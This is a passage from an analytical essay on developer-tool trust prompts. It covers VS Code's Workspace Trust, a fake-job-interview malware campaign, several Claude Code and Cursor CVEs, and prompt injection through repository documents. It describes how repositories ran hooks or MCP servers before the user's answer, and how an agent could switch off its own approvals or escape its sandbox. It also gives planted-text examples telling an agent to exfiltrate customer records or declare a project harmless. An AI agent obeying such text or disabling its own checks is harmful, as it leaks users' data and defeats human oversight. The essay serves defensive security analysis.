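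Some of Dias's colleagues also hid the Restricted Mode banner, leaving only the notice in the status bar. He thought this went too far, because the banner reminded him to be careful with code from the internet. None of these changes lets an untrusted project run anything.

Switching off Workspace Trust itself removes the protection. NXP's instruction to do this, described earlier, shows that a company can find the prompt inconvenient enough to tell people to remove it, but it doesn't show how many of them do. Any survey of people who "turned off the prompt" would have to separate those who followed NXP's instruction from users like Dias, who lost the dialog but kept the protection.

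Other complaints concern how well people understand the prompt. Visual Studio Magazine reported that one commenter in the January 2026 Hacker News argument admitted to not knowing precisely what Restricted Mode was after years of using the editor. Such a user can't easily judge whether to trust a folder. Another commenter described opening unfamiliar folders under time pressure. Imms, who had been defending the prompt, conceded that quick edits and log files were a good point and offered to pass the discussion on to the feature's owner. People doing these tasks rarely need to trust a folder, but the dialog made them decide before they could see a file.

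These few people cared enough to write, so their accounts can't show how common the problem is. Research on web browsers gives reason to doubt that everybody clicks through warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt measured how people responded to millions of security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People usually turned back at warnings about malware or phishing. However, Chrome users usually continued past warnings about a site's security certificate, which Firefox users did much less often.

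The study covers people using older browsers rather than code editors, but it suggests that a warning's type and design make a large difference in how people respond. A browser shows a malware warning because there is evidence against that particular site. VS Code's dialog appeared for every new folder, whether or not it contained anything suspicious. Certificate warnings are a closer comparison because they often appear on harmless sites, and people learn that continuing usually does no harm.

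### The fake job interviews

Dias wrote in July 2021 that nobody had yet exploited developers through VS Code. Attackers have since used the trust prompt as a step in a campaign called Contagious Interview, which Xhaflaire of the security company Jamf links to North Korea.

Microsoft dates the campaign to at least December 2022. The attackers approach developers by posing as recruiters for cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies. After technical discussions, they set a coding assignment that requires the developer to clone a repository and run a package in it. The package installs a backdoor that lets the attackers control the machine remotely.

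In recent intrusions, the attackers have also used VS Code. When the developer opens the repository, the editor asks whether they trust its authors. If they accept, an automatic task downloads and starts the backdoor. The attackers then look for cloud credentials, signing keys, cryptocurrency wallets and password databases, and some of their tools also record keystrokes and take screenshots. Xhaflaire saw further instructions reach one system about eight minutes after it was infected, so withdrawing trust from the folder that evening would be too late.

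Imms's account seems unfair to many of these victims, because it implies that they claimed to trust something they didn't. VS Code asks whether the user trusts the authors, and the attackers have just used an interview process to persuade the candidate that the authors are a real company. A candidate who accepts may be using the prompt exactly as Dias intended, but with false information. Microsoft adds that candidates are highly motivated and short of time, which lowers their suspicion. Refusing also seems pointless to a candidate who must run the project to complete the assignment.

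The same attacks can reach people who were never in an interview. *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware*, which uses Trend Micro's name for the North Korea-aligned group, explains that a victim who uploads a project also uploads the malicious task file. The file is easy to miss because file managers usually hide the `.vscode` folder. A colleague who clones the project then gets a trust prompt about code from somebody they know.

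Attackers who control a victim's machine also add malicious code to the victim's other projects. They rewrite the latest Git commit but keep its original author, date and message. Trend Micro found signs of infection in repositories belonging to DataStax, a database company, and Neutralinojs, an open-source project that developers had copied 495 times. The malicious commits in Neutralinojs went unnoticed for three days. Trend Micro couldn't confirm how the attackers got into either organization.

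A contributor can truthfully say that they trust a project's authors and still run code that attackers have added to it. Paying more attention to the prompt would help only if it led the contributor to inspect the files.

### What the counts leave out

Trend Micro scanned public code-hosting sites in late March 2026. Some of what it found has little to do with the trust prompt:

| Finding | Count | Role of the trust prompt |
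|---|---|---|
| Task files that download malware | 392 | The user must trust the folder before the task can run |
| Task files that start malware disguised as a font or image | 131 | The same |
| Repositories with malicious code added to their source files | More than 750 | None if the developer builds or runs the project outside the editor |
| Repositories containing the tool for rewriting commits | At least 101 | None, because the attackers already controlled a developer's machine |

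The figures overlap, since some repositories contained both a malicious task and added code. Trend Micro warns that they aren't counts of compromised developers, because one victim can infect several repositories and the attackers set up some themselves. The scan also missed private repositories and any that their owners had already cleaned, so the company thinks the true scale is probably larger. Microsoft and Jamf describe intrusions but don't give a total number of victims.

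Even a complete list of victims wouldn't show how often people accept the prompt, because people who refuse trust don't get infected and malware researchers don't count them. If investigators found 100 developers whom a malicious task had infected, perhaps only those 100 had opened the repository and all had trusted it. Or perhaps 10,000 had opened it and 9,900 had stayed in Restricted Mode. The prompt would have stopped none of the attacks in the first case and 99% of them in the second, but the list of victims would look the same.

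Developers can also be infected without accepting a prompt. In February 2026, Microsoft described a set of malicious repositories with three separate ways to start the same backdoor. One was a task that ran once the developer opened and trusted the folder. Another was hidden in a file that ran when the developer started the project's test server. The last ran when the developer started the project's backend, and it also sent the attackers any passwords and keys in the program's environment. A developer could refuse to trust the folder in VS Code, start the project from a separate terminal and still be infected. With Cursor's default settings, the developer wouldn't have seen a prompt at all.

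The attackers had also succeeded before they used VS Code tasks. Their earlier victims had agreed to run an unfamiliar package because a recruiter asked them to, and people willing to do that would probably accept a trust prompt too. So the campaign shows that the prompt doesn't protect some people who have already been deceived. It doesn't show that developers in general ignore the prompt, but it doesn't support Microsoft's confidence in it either.

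Microsoft and Trend Micro also give advice that relies less on the candidate's judgement. Both recommend doing interview assignments in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the developer deletes afterwards. Trend Micro calls isolation the most effective way to prevent the first infection. Isolation limits the damage whichever of the three routes the attackers use, as long as the developer keeps real credentials out of the virtual machine. Microsoft also advises organizations to make Restricted Mode the default for repositories from unknown sources and to have somebody review the automation files before anyone grants trust.

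### Automatic tasks, off by default

While the campaign was under way, Microsoft turned automatic tasks off by default in VS Code 1.109, released on 4 February 2026. According to the release notes, the change was meant to prevent unintended execution when a user opens a workspace.

Users had been able to restrict automatic tasks themselves for years. VonC (2022), answering a question on Stack Overflow, dated the setting to version 1.70 in July 2022 and listed three values, which allowed automatic tasks, prompted for permission in each folder, or blocked them. But developers had to know about automatic tasks to look for the setting, and those whom the recruiters deceived were unlikely to have looked.

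The Hacker News' *StoatWaffle Malware* (2026) wrongly calls the setting new, but it adds two useful details from the security company Abstract Security. A repository can no longer supply its own value for the setting, so an attacker can't turn automatic tasks back on from inside the project. Versions 1.109 and 1.110 also introduced a second prompt, which warns the user when a newly opened workspace contains an automatic task. The 1.109 release notes don't mention this prompt, but it is consistent with VS Code's current manual.

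In an up-to-date VS Code with default settings, a candidate in a fake job interview has to accept a second, more specific prompt after the trust prompt before the malicious task starts. Candidates who thought the trust prompt was about the recruiter may be surprised to learn that the project is set up to run a command immediately.

The protection is narrow, though. In some of the repositories that Microsoft examined, the attackers had hidden code in a dictionary file as a fallback in case the editor restricted tasks. The routes through the test server and the backend don't use editor tasks. This supports Imms's argument that disabling one feature can't protect somebody who trusts a malicious folder, although the protection does remove the route that required the least from the victim.

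The second prompt also partly reverses Microsoft's 2021 decision to combine separate warnings because people were getting too many of them. The extra interruption may be worthwhile here, because few people expect a project to run a command as soon as they open it, and the prompt appears only when a project has such a task. If Microsoft also added separate prompts for linters, debuggers and MCP servers, people would again get too many warnings.

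### Restricted Mode first

The change in June 2026 was larger. In January, Imms had told critics that VS Code should probably open a few locations in Restricted Mode without asking, such as the temporary folder, the root of the disk and the user's home folder. According to Visual Studio Magazine, he filed a request to stop asking in system and temporary folders. But he doubted that the editor would ever open every folder in Restricted Mode without asking.

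Five months later, version 1.126 did this for all new folders. Microsoft made a small technical change, switching the startup prompt's default from "once" to "never", the value that dillonhafer had recommended and Dias had used in 2021. The VS Code release notes don't cite user tests or the fake interviews, or explain why a design that failed in testing in 2021 should work now.

Both designs open the folder in Restricted Mode, show a passive notice and wait until the user needs something. But they differ in ways that may help VS Code's users.

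The banner across the top of the window is much harder to overlook than the small icons that test users missed in 2021. People who try to use the terminal, run a task or start debugging also learn right away, from a trust prompt, why it didn't work.

Existing users are also better off than in 2021, when they updated the editor and found that projects they had used for years were untrusted. By 2026, many had already trusted their projects or a parent folder, and the new default applies only to folders that VS Code hasn't seen before.

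The old confusion is most likely to return when a feature is disabled and the user doesn't try to start it. Suppose a developer opens *tide-tables* with the linter's extension off. The editor shows no warnings in the code and no prompt, so the developer may conclude that the code has no mistakes or that the linter is broken, much as the participants in Microsoft's studies did. A developer who has hidden the banner is even less likely to find the cause.

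Restricted Mode blocks more than it did in 2021, including agents. People who work mainly with agents may therefore grant trust almost as soon as the window opens, so for them the new default mostly means granting it in a banner instead of a dialog.

### A later question and narrower answers

When the editor asks later, people can first look at the task file, as Xhaflaire and Trend Micro recommend, or notice that the project isn't what they expected. Those who only wanted to read the project can close the window without answering. They probably benefit most from the change, because the old default made them choose between two options before they knew whether they needed either.

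It is less clear that browsing the repository would protect the candidate in a fake interview. The repositories resemble legitimate projects, and Trend Micro found that the attackers often put so many spaces before their malicious code that it started beyond the right edge of the screen. Browsing mainly helps people who know where to look, and an ordinary-looking project could even reassure others.

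A prompt that appears when the user opens a terminal interrupts something they already want to do, and accepting it is the quickest way to continue. At startup, they have usually not begun anything yet. The terminal prompt may also appear while they are typing, so a keypress meant for the terminal could grant trust to the folder. Microsoft would need to test the two prompts against each other to learn which leads to more careless answers.

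Removing the Trust Parent button sharpens this trade-off. In 2021, Microsoft's main remedy for repeated prompts was to let users trust a parent folder. The startup dialog, which had a checkbox for doing this, also no longer appears by default. Fewer people will now trust a whole folder of projects by accident, but those who don't know about the list of trusted folders will have to decide about each new project separately, which is how dillonhafer says he learned to click without thinking.

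Microsoft is in the best position to measure the effect of the new default. Dias's post shows that in 2021 the company could already measure how often people granted trust through the passive notification. It could now compare the months before and after June 2026 and publish how many new folders stay in Restricted Mode until the user closes them, how soon people trust the others, and how many people disable the feature. If most users trust every folder within a few seconds, the new default has changed little.

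Those figures still wouldn't show whether people trust the right folders. An employer could test that much as many already test responses to phishing emails, by giving developers a mixture of ordinary repositories and ones containing a harmless but suspicious task, then comparing how often they trust each kind. If 95% of developers trusted the ordinary repositories and 94% trusted the suspicious ones, the prompt would be doing almost nothing to help them tell the two apart.

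## Whether the trust check holds against the repository's own files

Refusing to trust a suspicious folder protects a developer only if the program waits for the answer. Before an editor or agent can show its trust prompt, it has to start up, identify the folder it is in and look up any earlier decision. While doing this, it may read some of the repository's files, which an attacker may have written.

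If the user's approval is the security boundary, as Anthropic and Microsoft hold, nothing in the repository may take effect before the user answers the trust prompt. The repository also must not be able to suppress the prompt or extend an old answer to something new. Since mid-2025, researchers have found violations of each rule, mostly in Claude Code and Cursor.

### Configuration used before the answer

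Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three problems that their company, Check Point, reported to Anthropic in 2025. In July they found that a hook in a repository ran as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt, although the prompt said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Anthropic strengthened the warning in August. The hook ran only after the user accepted the prompt, and Anthropic now considers this intended behaviour.

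The next two problems breached the trust boundary itself. Anthropic's new warning mentioned MCP servers, so the researchers looked for a way to start one before the user answered. Claude Code accepted settings from the repository that approved the project's MCP servers in advance, and it acted on them at startup. In the researchers' test, the calculator opened while the trust prompt was still waiting for an answer. Anthropic published this flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-59536.

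Anthropic's fix made MCP servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings. But Adversa AI points out that Claude Code still accepted those settings from the repository. Adversa's TrustFall demonstration later relied on them.

CVE-2026-21852 allowed a project to redirect Claude Code's requests from Anthropic's servers to another address without starting a program. The researchers recorded Claude Code's traffic and saw several requests leave before they had answered the trust prompt. Every request contained their API key, the credential that identifies an account and allows it to be billed. A malicious repository could therefore have collected the key of anyone who started Claude Code in it, even someone who then refused to trust it.

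Anthropic's developer platform lets a team store files in a shared workspace, and any key that belongs to the workspace gives access to them. The researchers found a way around the platform's limits on downloading these files, so one stolen key could expose a whole team's files.

Accounts differ on how Anthropic fixed this. Donenfeld and Vanunu say Claude Code now makes no requests until the user accepts the prompt, while Adversa reports in its table of past fixes that projects can no longer change the address. Delaying requests would protect only users who refuse, because the key would still go to the attacker's address once a user accepted. OpenAI's Codex CLI avoids the problem by never letting a project choose the model provider.

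### Repositories that suppressed the prompt

In two other flaws, Claude Code let the repository influence whether the trust prompt appeared at all.

OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes a flaw in which Claude Code determined the session's permission mode before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. It read the mode from several settings files, including the repository's. If the repository's settings selected the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code skipped the trust prompt too.

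Skipping the trust prompt may be reasonable when the user has chosen that mode, since they have already said they don't want to be asked. But Claude Code also skipped it when the repository had chosen the mode, so the user lost both the trust prompt and the later permission prompts without being asked about either.

CVE-2026-40068 was a flaw in how Claude Code decided whether to trust a folder. Git lets a developer keep several working copies of one repository in separate folders, called worktrees, and a small file tells Git where to find the data they share. Claude Code used this file to decide whether a folder belonged to a repository the user had already trusted, but it didn't validate the file's contents, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. A malicious repository's file could name a folder the user had trusted, and Claude Code would then skip the trust prompt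 and run the malicious repository's hooks.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), the attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder. This is hard when the target is a stranger but easier when it is a company that sets up all its developers' machines the same way.

Adversa argued in May 2026 that Anthropic had patched three flaws in six months without reviewing their common cause: projects could supply powerful settings. It wanted Anthropic to block every setting that lets more code run, or require separate confirmation for it. That would have prevented the permission-mode flaw but not the worktree flaw, because the misleading file was a Git file, not a Claude Code setting. The worktree flaw also first appeared in version 2.1.63, after Anthropic had fixed the permission-mode flaw in 2.1.53. A review therefore has to cover everything the trust check reads, and Anthropic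 has to repeat it when the check changes.

### One tool running another tool's hooks

CVE-2026-48124 was a flaw in Cursor that arose from its compatibility with Claude hooks. Before version 3.0.0, Cursor could run hooks from `.claude/settings.local.json` without a dedicated approval. Claude Code checks whether a repository has supplied this file, but that check did not protect people who opened the repository in Cursor.

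According to Debian's security tracker, the hooks ran when an agent finished its turn, and the file containing them could come from the repository or from the agent itself. An agent whose commands run in a sandbox could therefore write a hook that later ran outside it, and the tracker lists sandbox escape among the possible consequences.

A Cursor user who has never installed Claude Code also has little reason to look inside a folder named `.claude`. If developers let their product read another product's configuration, they have to add their own trust check for it.

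### Approvals that outlasted what the user saw

A tool can ask for approval at the right time but later apply that approval to something else. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed this in Cursor, which asked users to approve each MCP server before it first started. Cursor stored the approval under the server's name and didn't check whether the command had changed.

In *tide-tables*, the contributor could have added a harmless harbour lookup, waited for the developer to approve it and then replaced its command. Cursor would have run the new command after the developer's next update, and again each time the project opened. Since version 1.3, any change to a server's definition, even an extra space, brings the approval prompt back. Cursor's release notes didn't mention the fix, but the researchers confirmed it by testing.

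The change can also come from the agent. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how Copilot's agent in VS Code could edit workspace files without asking and save the edits to disk immediately. One project setting turned off confirmation for all the agent's tools. An agent that followed a malicious instruction could therefore switch off its own approvals and then run any command. A user who read every file before trusting the folder might have found nothing wrong with the settings, because the agent changed them afterwards.

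Microsoft was already tracking the problem when it received the report, and two other researchers had also found it. In August 2025, Microsoft released a fix for the vulnerability, which is numbered CVE-2025-53773. The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists versions of Visual Studio 2022, but the blog demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a separate product.

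The next month, VS Code added a broader protection. According to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now asks before editing system folders, files outside the workspace or dotfiles (files whose names start with a dot, which often contain configuration). This matters because Embrace The Red had told Microsoft that an agent could also write a task file, add an MCP server or change another agent's settings. Microsoft also renamed the setting that approves every tool and made users turn it on again, with a warning this time, because it had seen people enable it without considering the consequences.

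The confirmation doesn't cover every file that can run. In *tide-tables*, the linter's extension will run the repository's own copy of the linter, which is ordinary code that the agent may edit as part of its job. The August fix may also have had a gap. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces a November 2025 social media post in which a researcher claims to have bypassed that fix, and says that Microsoft released another fix as CVE-2025-64660. The post doesn't explain the method, so it is weak evidence about what went wrong.

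The table gives the versions and dates for the numbered flaws:

| Flaw | Affected versions | Dates | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536: MCP servers started before the answer | Claude Code before 1.0.111 | Reported 3 September 2025, fixed 22 September | Donenfeld and Vanunu; Adversa AI |
| CVE-2026-21852: API key sent before the answer | Claude Code before 2.0.65 | Reported 28 October 2025, fixed 28 December | Donenfeld and Vanunu; Adversa AI |
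| CVE-2026-33068: permission mode suppressed the prompt | Claude Code before 2.1.53 | Published 20 March 2026 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-40068: false folder identity suppressed the prompt | Claude Code 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 | Published 24 April 2026 | GitLab |
| CVE-2026-48124: Claude hooks ran in Cursor | Cursor before 3.0.0 | Not given in the record | Debian's security tracker |
| CVE-2025-54136: approval survived a changed command | Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier | Reported 16 July 2025, fixed 29 July | Charikov and colleagues; CVELogic's *CVE-2025-54136* |
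| CVE-2025-53773: agent switched off its own approvals | Visual Studio 2022, from 17.14.0 until 17.14.12 | Reported 29 June 2025, fixed 12 August | Embrace The Red; MITRE |

### The ordering rule

Together, the fixes imply an order in which a program should start:

1. Identify the folder without relying on anything the repository can falsify.
2. Look up the user's decision in a record kept outside the repository.
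3. If there is no decision, ask, and until the user answers, start no program and contact no address that the repository has chosen.
4. Load the project's configuration only after a yes.
5. Ask again before using a command that has changed since the user approved it, or before letting an agent change its own permissions.

The program can still read configuration files before the user answers the trust prompt. Gemini CLI has to read them to list a project's hooks and servers in that prompt. But the program must treat what it reads only as text to display.

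Identifying the folder safely is hard because the usual way to find out which repository it belongs to is to run Git, which can execute the repository's code.

The makers of these tools broadly accept the first four steps. Anthropic declined Adversa's report about code that runs after the user accepts the trust prompt, but it patched all four numbered flaws in which Claude Code skipped the prompt or acted before the user answered it. The makers agree less on the last step. Cursor applies it to changed MCP servers and VS Code applies it to an agent's edits, but neither VS Code nor Claude Code shows the trust prompt again when an update changes a hook in a trusted folder.

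### Approving a path or approving contents

direnv, a command-line tool, takes the stricter approach. It sets environment variables for a project when the developer's shell enters the folder, and to do this it runs a script called `.envrc`. Its manual explains that without a check, any repository a developer pulled or archive they unpacked could wipe their hard drive as soon as they entered the folder. direnv therefore blocks the script until the user runs `direnv allow`. This approval covers only the contents the script had at the time. If an update changes the script, direnv blocks it again.

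Suppose the developer reads the configuration in *tide-tables* on Monday and trusts the folder. On Thursday, someone steals the contributor's account and publishes an update. It puts a new command in the Claude Code hook, alters the repository's copy of the linter and corrects a typo in the README. The developer downloads the update on Friday. What happens next depends on what the tool recorded on Monday:

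| Change in the update | Tool recorded the folder's path | Tool recorded the contents of configuration files | Tool recorded the contents of every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| New command in the hook | Runs without a question | The tool asks again | The tool asks again |
| Altered linter at the same path | Runs without a question | Runs without a question | The tool asks again |
| Corrected typo | No question | No question | The tool asks again |

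VS Code and Claude Code record trust by folder path, so whoever stole the account gets everything the developer granted on Monday. According to Anthropic, Claude Code makes one exception and doesn't save trust granted in the user's home folder, so the prompt returns at each launch.

Recording the contents of configuration files catches the new hook but misses the altered linter, because the setting still contains the same path. Recording every file catches both, but the tool would then prompt the developer about the typo. It would also prompt after every save unless it exempted the developer's own edits.

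direnv has the same gap as the middle column. Its function reference, direnv (2019), warns that an approved `.envrc` can load other scripts that direnv doesn't check. An `.envrc` can also put a project folder first among the places where the shell looks for programs, and a later update can then change the programs inside.

Since direnv 2.38.0, an `.envrc` can list other files whose contents need approval, such as a lock file that leads to code being run. The repository's author writes this list, but a later attacker can't quietly remove a file from it, because that would change the `.envrc` and direnv would require approval again.

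Content-based approval can burden users with repeated prompts even when it covers only one file. In a GitHub discussion, a direnv user asked for a way to approve a folder on the first visit and accept later changes without another prompt. Users can allow this by listing folders in direnv's configuration file, which makes direnv load their scripts "regardless of contents". The manual advises great care, because anyone who can write to such a folder, including a collaborator on the repository, can run code on the user's machine. VS Code has the same weakness in every trusted folder.

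Content-based approval seems worth the interruption for hooks, automatic tasks and MCP server definitions. These entries probably change much less often than source code, and a prompt could show the old and new commands side by side. An attacker could still change the linter instead, but would have to hide the change in code that the developer runs anyway. Editing a configuration file would no longer be enough to start a new command at the next session.

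### Runs with nobody to ask

In a headless run, nobody can answer the trust prompt. The program can refuse to start, ignore the project's configuration or continue as if the user had said yes. By default, Claude Code does the last of these for hooks and MCP servers.

Adversa tested this on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running jobs when code changes. Anthropic's official action for running Claude Code there automatically approves the project's MCP servers, so an attacker only needs to put a server definition in the repository. Adversa added one to a repository it owned and put a fake secret in the job's environment. Within seconds of the job starting, the server sent all the job's environment variables, including the fake secret, to an outside address.

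The danger is greatest when a project uses Claude Code to review changes proposed by strangers. A stranger can include a new MCP server in the proposed change, and the server will start before anyone has read it. How much the stranger gains depends on which credentials the job has. Adversa's test showed that the server runs and can send out what it finds, but the secret it found was one Adversa had planted.

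Anthropic confirms in its documentation as of September 2026 that headless sessions do this "even in a folder you've never trusted", although they block any model action that would need a permission prompt.

Anthropic's remedy is bare mode, in which Claude Code doesn't look for hooks, MCP servers, plugins or instruction files. The model can still use the shell and edit files. Whoever sets up the job can supply the configuration it needs through command-line options. If the maintainer of *tide-tables* wanted the harbour lookup in automatic reviews, they could pass in a definition they had checked, and a proposed change to the repository's own definition would have no effect.

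Anthropic recommends bare mode for scripts and plans to make it the default for headless runs. It presents the mode mainly as a way to start faster and get the same result on every machine, so someone worried about untrusted repositories might not realize it is meant for them. Until the default changes, whoever writes the job in effect agrees in advance to trust every branch it processes.

Adversa advises against running Claude Code on strangers' changes at all. If a project needs headless runs, it suggests limiting them to code that someone has reviewed and merged, and keeping production credentials off the machine. A reviewer who reads a change to the MCP file before it is merged is approving the file's contents, much as a direnv user does.

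### Comparable flaws in VS Code

VS Code's own check has failed too, usually because it missed something it should have restricted. Restricted Mode blocks only the project settings that Microsoft has marked as dangerous, and a setting that was never registered can't be marked. The security researcher Ammar Askar therefore searched the editor's source code for unregistered settings that it still used.

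One such setting held the address from which VS Code downloaded its experiments, which Microsoft uses to try out features on some users. An untrusted folder could change this address, and the attacker's server could then make VS Code display an official-looking message. If the user clicked it, VS Code could install an extension written by the attacker. Askar reported this on 3 April 2023, and Microsoft fixed it on 24 May. Microsoft rated it moderate and classified it as spoofing, perhaps because the attack needed a click. Askar objected that it let an attacker run any code.

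The extension for the Go programming language had a similar problem. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-68120 (GCVE-0-2025-68120)* (2025) attributes it to an incomplete list of disallowed inputs in versions before 0.52.1. The maintainers disabled the extension in Restricted Mode, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68120 Detail*, instead of trying to complete the list. This is safer because an overlooked setting can no longer do harm in an untrusted folder, but people who only want to read Go code there lose the extension's help.

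Restricted Mode also depends on the safety of the features it leaves on. STAR Labs' *Breaking Out of Restricted Mode* (2025) describes a flaw in how VS Code, up to version 1.89.1, displayed errors from Jupyter notebooks. A malicious notebook could run a script in the display area and from there run code on the machine, even though VS Code had correctly put the untrusted folder in Restricted Mode.

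Microsoft fixed three more flaws in 2026 that might involve Workspace Trust. *CVE-2026-57102*, published in July and listed by OSV, involves functionality from an untrusted source. In September, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-70334* (2026) described another incomplete list of disallowed inputs, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-81379* (2026) described a check that didn't fail securely. Each description mentions that an attacker could bypass "a security feature" but doesn't identify it. VS Code has several, including agent approvals and publisher trust, so these records don't show whether the flaws affected Workspace Trust.

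The known flaws also can't be turned into a failure rate for any product. The record depends on what researchers looked for, found and reported, and on what the makers chose to publish. Where the dates of both the report and the fix are known, the makers took between 13 and 61 days to fix the flaw, but those figures don't show how long attackers could have used it beforehand or whether any did. Claude Code has more records than most of its competitors, which may mean that its check is weaker or that more people have tested it. Cursor's editor has no trust prompt by default, so researchers can't report ways to bypass one in that setup.

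## Whether trusting a folder covers the text an agent reads

A trust check can work as intended and still leave an agent open to prompt injection. Microsoft designed Workspace Trust to stop a folder from running code. Coding agents came to VS Code later, and they act on the text they read in the folder. Once the user trusts the folder, the trust state doesn't distinguish text the maintainer wrote from text a stranger wrote.

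Trusting or distrusting a folder as a whole is reasonable for code. One malicious file can do as much damage as a hundred, so anyone who doubts one file has reason not to run the others. But a malicious sentence does no harm if the agent reads it without acting on it, and the same page may contain facts the agent needs. A useful trust label for text would therefore limit what the agent does after reading a passage.

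### A supplier's document in a company repository

Suppose a ferry company keeps its timetable program in a private repository that only employees can change. On Monday, a developer clones it and trusts the folder in VS Code. On Tuesday, a company that makes tide gauges emails a description of its new data format, and a colleague saves the document in the repository's `docs` folder. The colleague doesn't read a paragraph near the end, which contains a request for any coding agent to send the ferry company's customer records to an outside address. On Wednesday, the developer downloads the update and asks an agent to adapt the program to the new format, and the agent opens the document.

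VS Code's trust state doesn't change at any point. VS Code doesn't ask about the downloaded update because the folder's path is already on the user's trusted list, and it doesn't ask when the document is opened because the colleague saved the file in the repository, inside that folder. If the developer had opened the same file from a downloads folder, outside the workspace, VS Code would have asked about it.

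The developer's answer on Monday was also correct. The question in the trust prompt is about the people who wrote the files, and everyone who can change *ferry-times* is an honest employee. But the supplier wrote the document, and the colleague only added it. Git records the colleague as the change's author, so a tool that checked the repository's history wouldn't identify the supplier either.

Workspace Trust has only two values, and neither fits this document, because the agent should use the document's field names and units but ignore its requests. If the developer notices the paragraph and withdraws trust, VS Code turns off the agent, the terminal and the debugger for the company's entire product because of a few lines in one file. CoCo Desktop withholds `AGENTS.md` until the user trusts the folder, but this rule has the same limit because it also applies one decision to everything in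 the folder.

Some of the text an agent reads comes from outside the open folder, for example from a web page or an MCP server. GitHub (2026) reports in its notes on the spring releases of Copilot for VS Code that the editor now also looks for instruction files in the folders above the open one, up to the root of the repository.

The paragraph in the supplier's document may still fail if the model recognizes it as out of place or the developer refuses the command it leads to. Those protections depend on the model and the approval settings, not on Workspace Trust.

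### What VS Code's documentation recommends

Microsoft doesn't claim that trusting a folder makes its text safe. VS Code's guide to trust and safety warns that content fetched for a task isn't automatically a trustworthy instruction, even if the user authorized the service that supplied it. The guide also says that trust permits access or execution but doesn't certify the results.

Microsoft's main safeguard for an unfamiliar project is Restricted Mode, which turns agents off. Visual Studio Code's manual advises users to leave a project in this mode until they have reviewed it for malicious content. This is sound advice for somebody who has just cloned *tide-tables*, but it does little for *ferry-times*, which was harmless when the developer trusted it. The manual describes no second review when new text arrives.

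VS Code has one check on text that depends on where the text came from. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the user first decides whether the agent may contact a web address, then whether the fetched text may enter the conversation. The second decision is meant to help prevent prompt injection, but it belongs to an older harness that Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027. VS Code's security guide explains that in Copilot sessions, users who approve an address get no separate prompt to review the response before the model uses it.

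Users who move to the newer harness are still asked about a web page's address, but no longer about its text. The loss may be small in practice, since few people will read a long page closely enough to find one planted sentence.

### Asking an agent to do the reviewing

Microsoft's advice leaves the review to the developer. A repository may contain thousands of files, and in some cases that Trend Micro examined, attackers had placed their code past the right edge of the screen. An agent could help find such code because it reads the whole line, including any part that is off-screen. But VS Code requires the developer to trust the folder before an agent can help with the review.

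After trusting a folder, the developer can restrict the agent. Claude sessions in VS Code have a Plan mode for outlining an approach before changing anything, and users can deselect many tools, though not some built-in ones, according to the security guide. These restrictions apply only to the agent, and the repository's linter, debugging configuration and MCP servers are available as soon as the developer trusts the folder.

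None of the products compared earlier documents a read-only agent as the standard behaviour of its restricted state, but several come close:

- Codex CLI can work in an untrusted project without loading the project's configuration. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) describes a separate sandbox policy under which the agent's commands can read the workspace but write nothing. A developer could combine the two.
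- Gemini CLI and IBM's Bob ask before every tool call in an untrusted folder, so a patient user could allow the reads and refuse everything else.
- Zed leaves its agent on in Restricted Mode.
- On GitHub's own servers, GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* defines the agent as a process that runs in an untrusted context with read-only permissions on GitHub.

Microsoft could therefore offer a reviewing agent in Restricted Mode without inventing much. It would need to keep the agent inside the folder and off the network, as well as stop it from writing files, because an agent that can read the developer's keys and fetch a web page can leak the keys without changing a file.

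The review could still be wrong, because the agent would base it on text the attacker wrote. The attacker could add a sentence to the README telling the agent to report that the project is harmless. If the developer then trusted the folder because of that report, the attacker would in effect have answered the trust prompt. A reviewing agent would be more useful for finding risks than for clearing a project, because the developer can open the file to check a reported automatic task but learns little from a review that finds nothing.

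### Marks that stay with a file

Windows has long had a way to label files by origin. When a browser or mail program saves a file from the internet, it usually attaches a small hidden record called the Mark of the Web, which marks the file as coming from the internet zone and sometimes includes the address it came from. The record stays with the file when the user moves it to another folder on the same disk. Other programs can read the record and treat the file with more caution.

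Microsoft Office uses such a mark to decide when to block macros, which are small programs inside documents. For years, attackers used macros to infect people who opened attachments. Office showed a yellow bar with a button that enabled macros, so one click was enough. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office on Windows would block macros by default in files that carried the mark. The new bar has no such button. Microsoft began the change that spring, paused it in July after complaints and resumed it later that month.

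The mark improves on a trust prompt because Office can act on a file's origin without asking the user to judge its author, and because a company's own unmarked macros keep working on the same machine. Users can still remove the mark in the file's properties, but this takes a deliberate step outside the document.

The mark can also be lost. It disappears if the user copies the file to a disk format that can't store it, and attackers have exploited unpacking programs that failed to pass it from an archive to the extracted files. Office also lets users designate folders as trusted locations, where macros run regardless of a file's mark. This exception has the same weakness as Workspace Trust because it depends on the folder.

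Files in a Git clone normally carry no such mark, because Git writes them itself and doesn't label them as downloads. If someone downloads the same project as a ZIP file through a browser, the archive is marked, and Windows' own unpacking tool passes the mark to the files. Git also doesn't store the mark, so if the supplier's document had one on the colleague's computer, the copy the developer received on Wednesday would have lacked it.

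Even if Git preserved the mark, the mark would apply to a whole file. An agent mixes text from many files in one conversation and writes new text based on all of it, so a label for agents has to follow the content through both steps.

### Tracking untrusted text through an agent

Two research systems from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, try to do this. Both assume that an attacker may mislead the model, and both use ordinary code outside the model to decide which actions go ahead.

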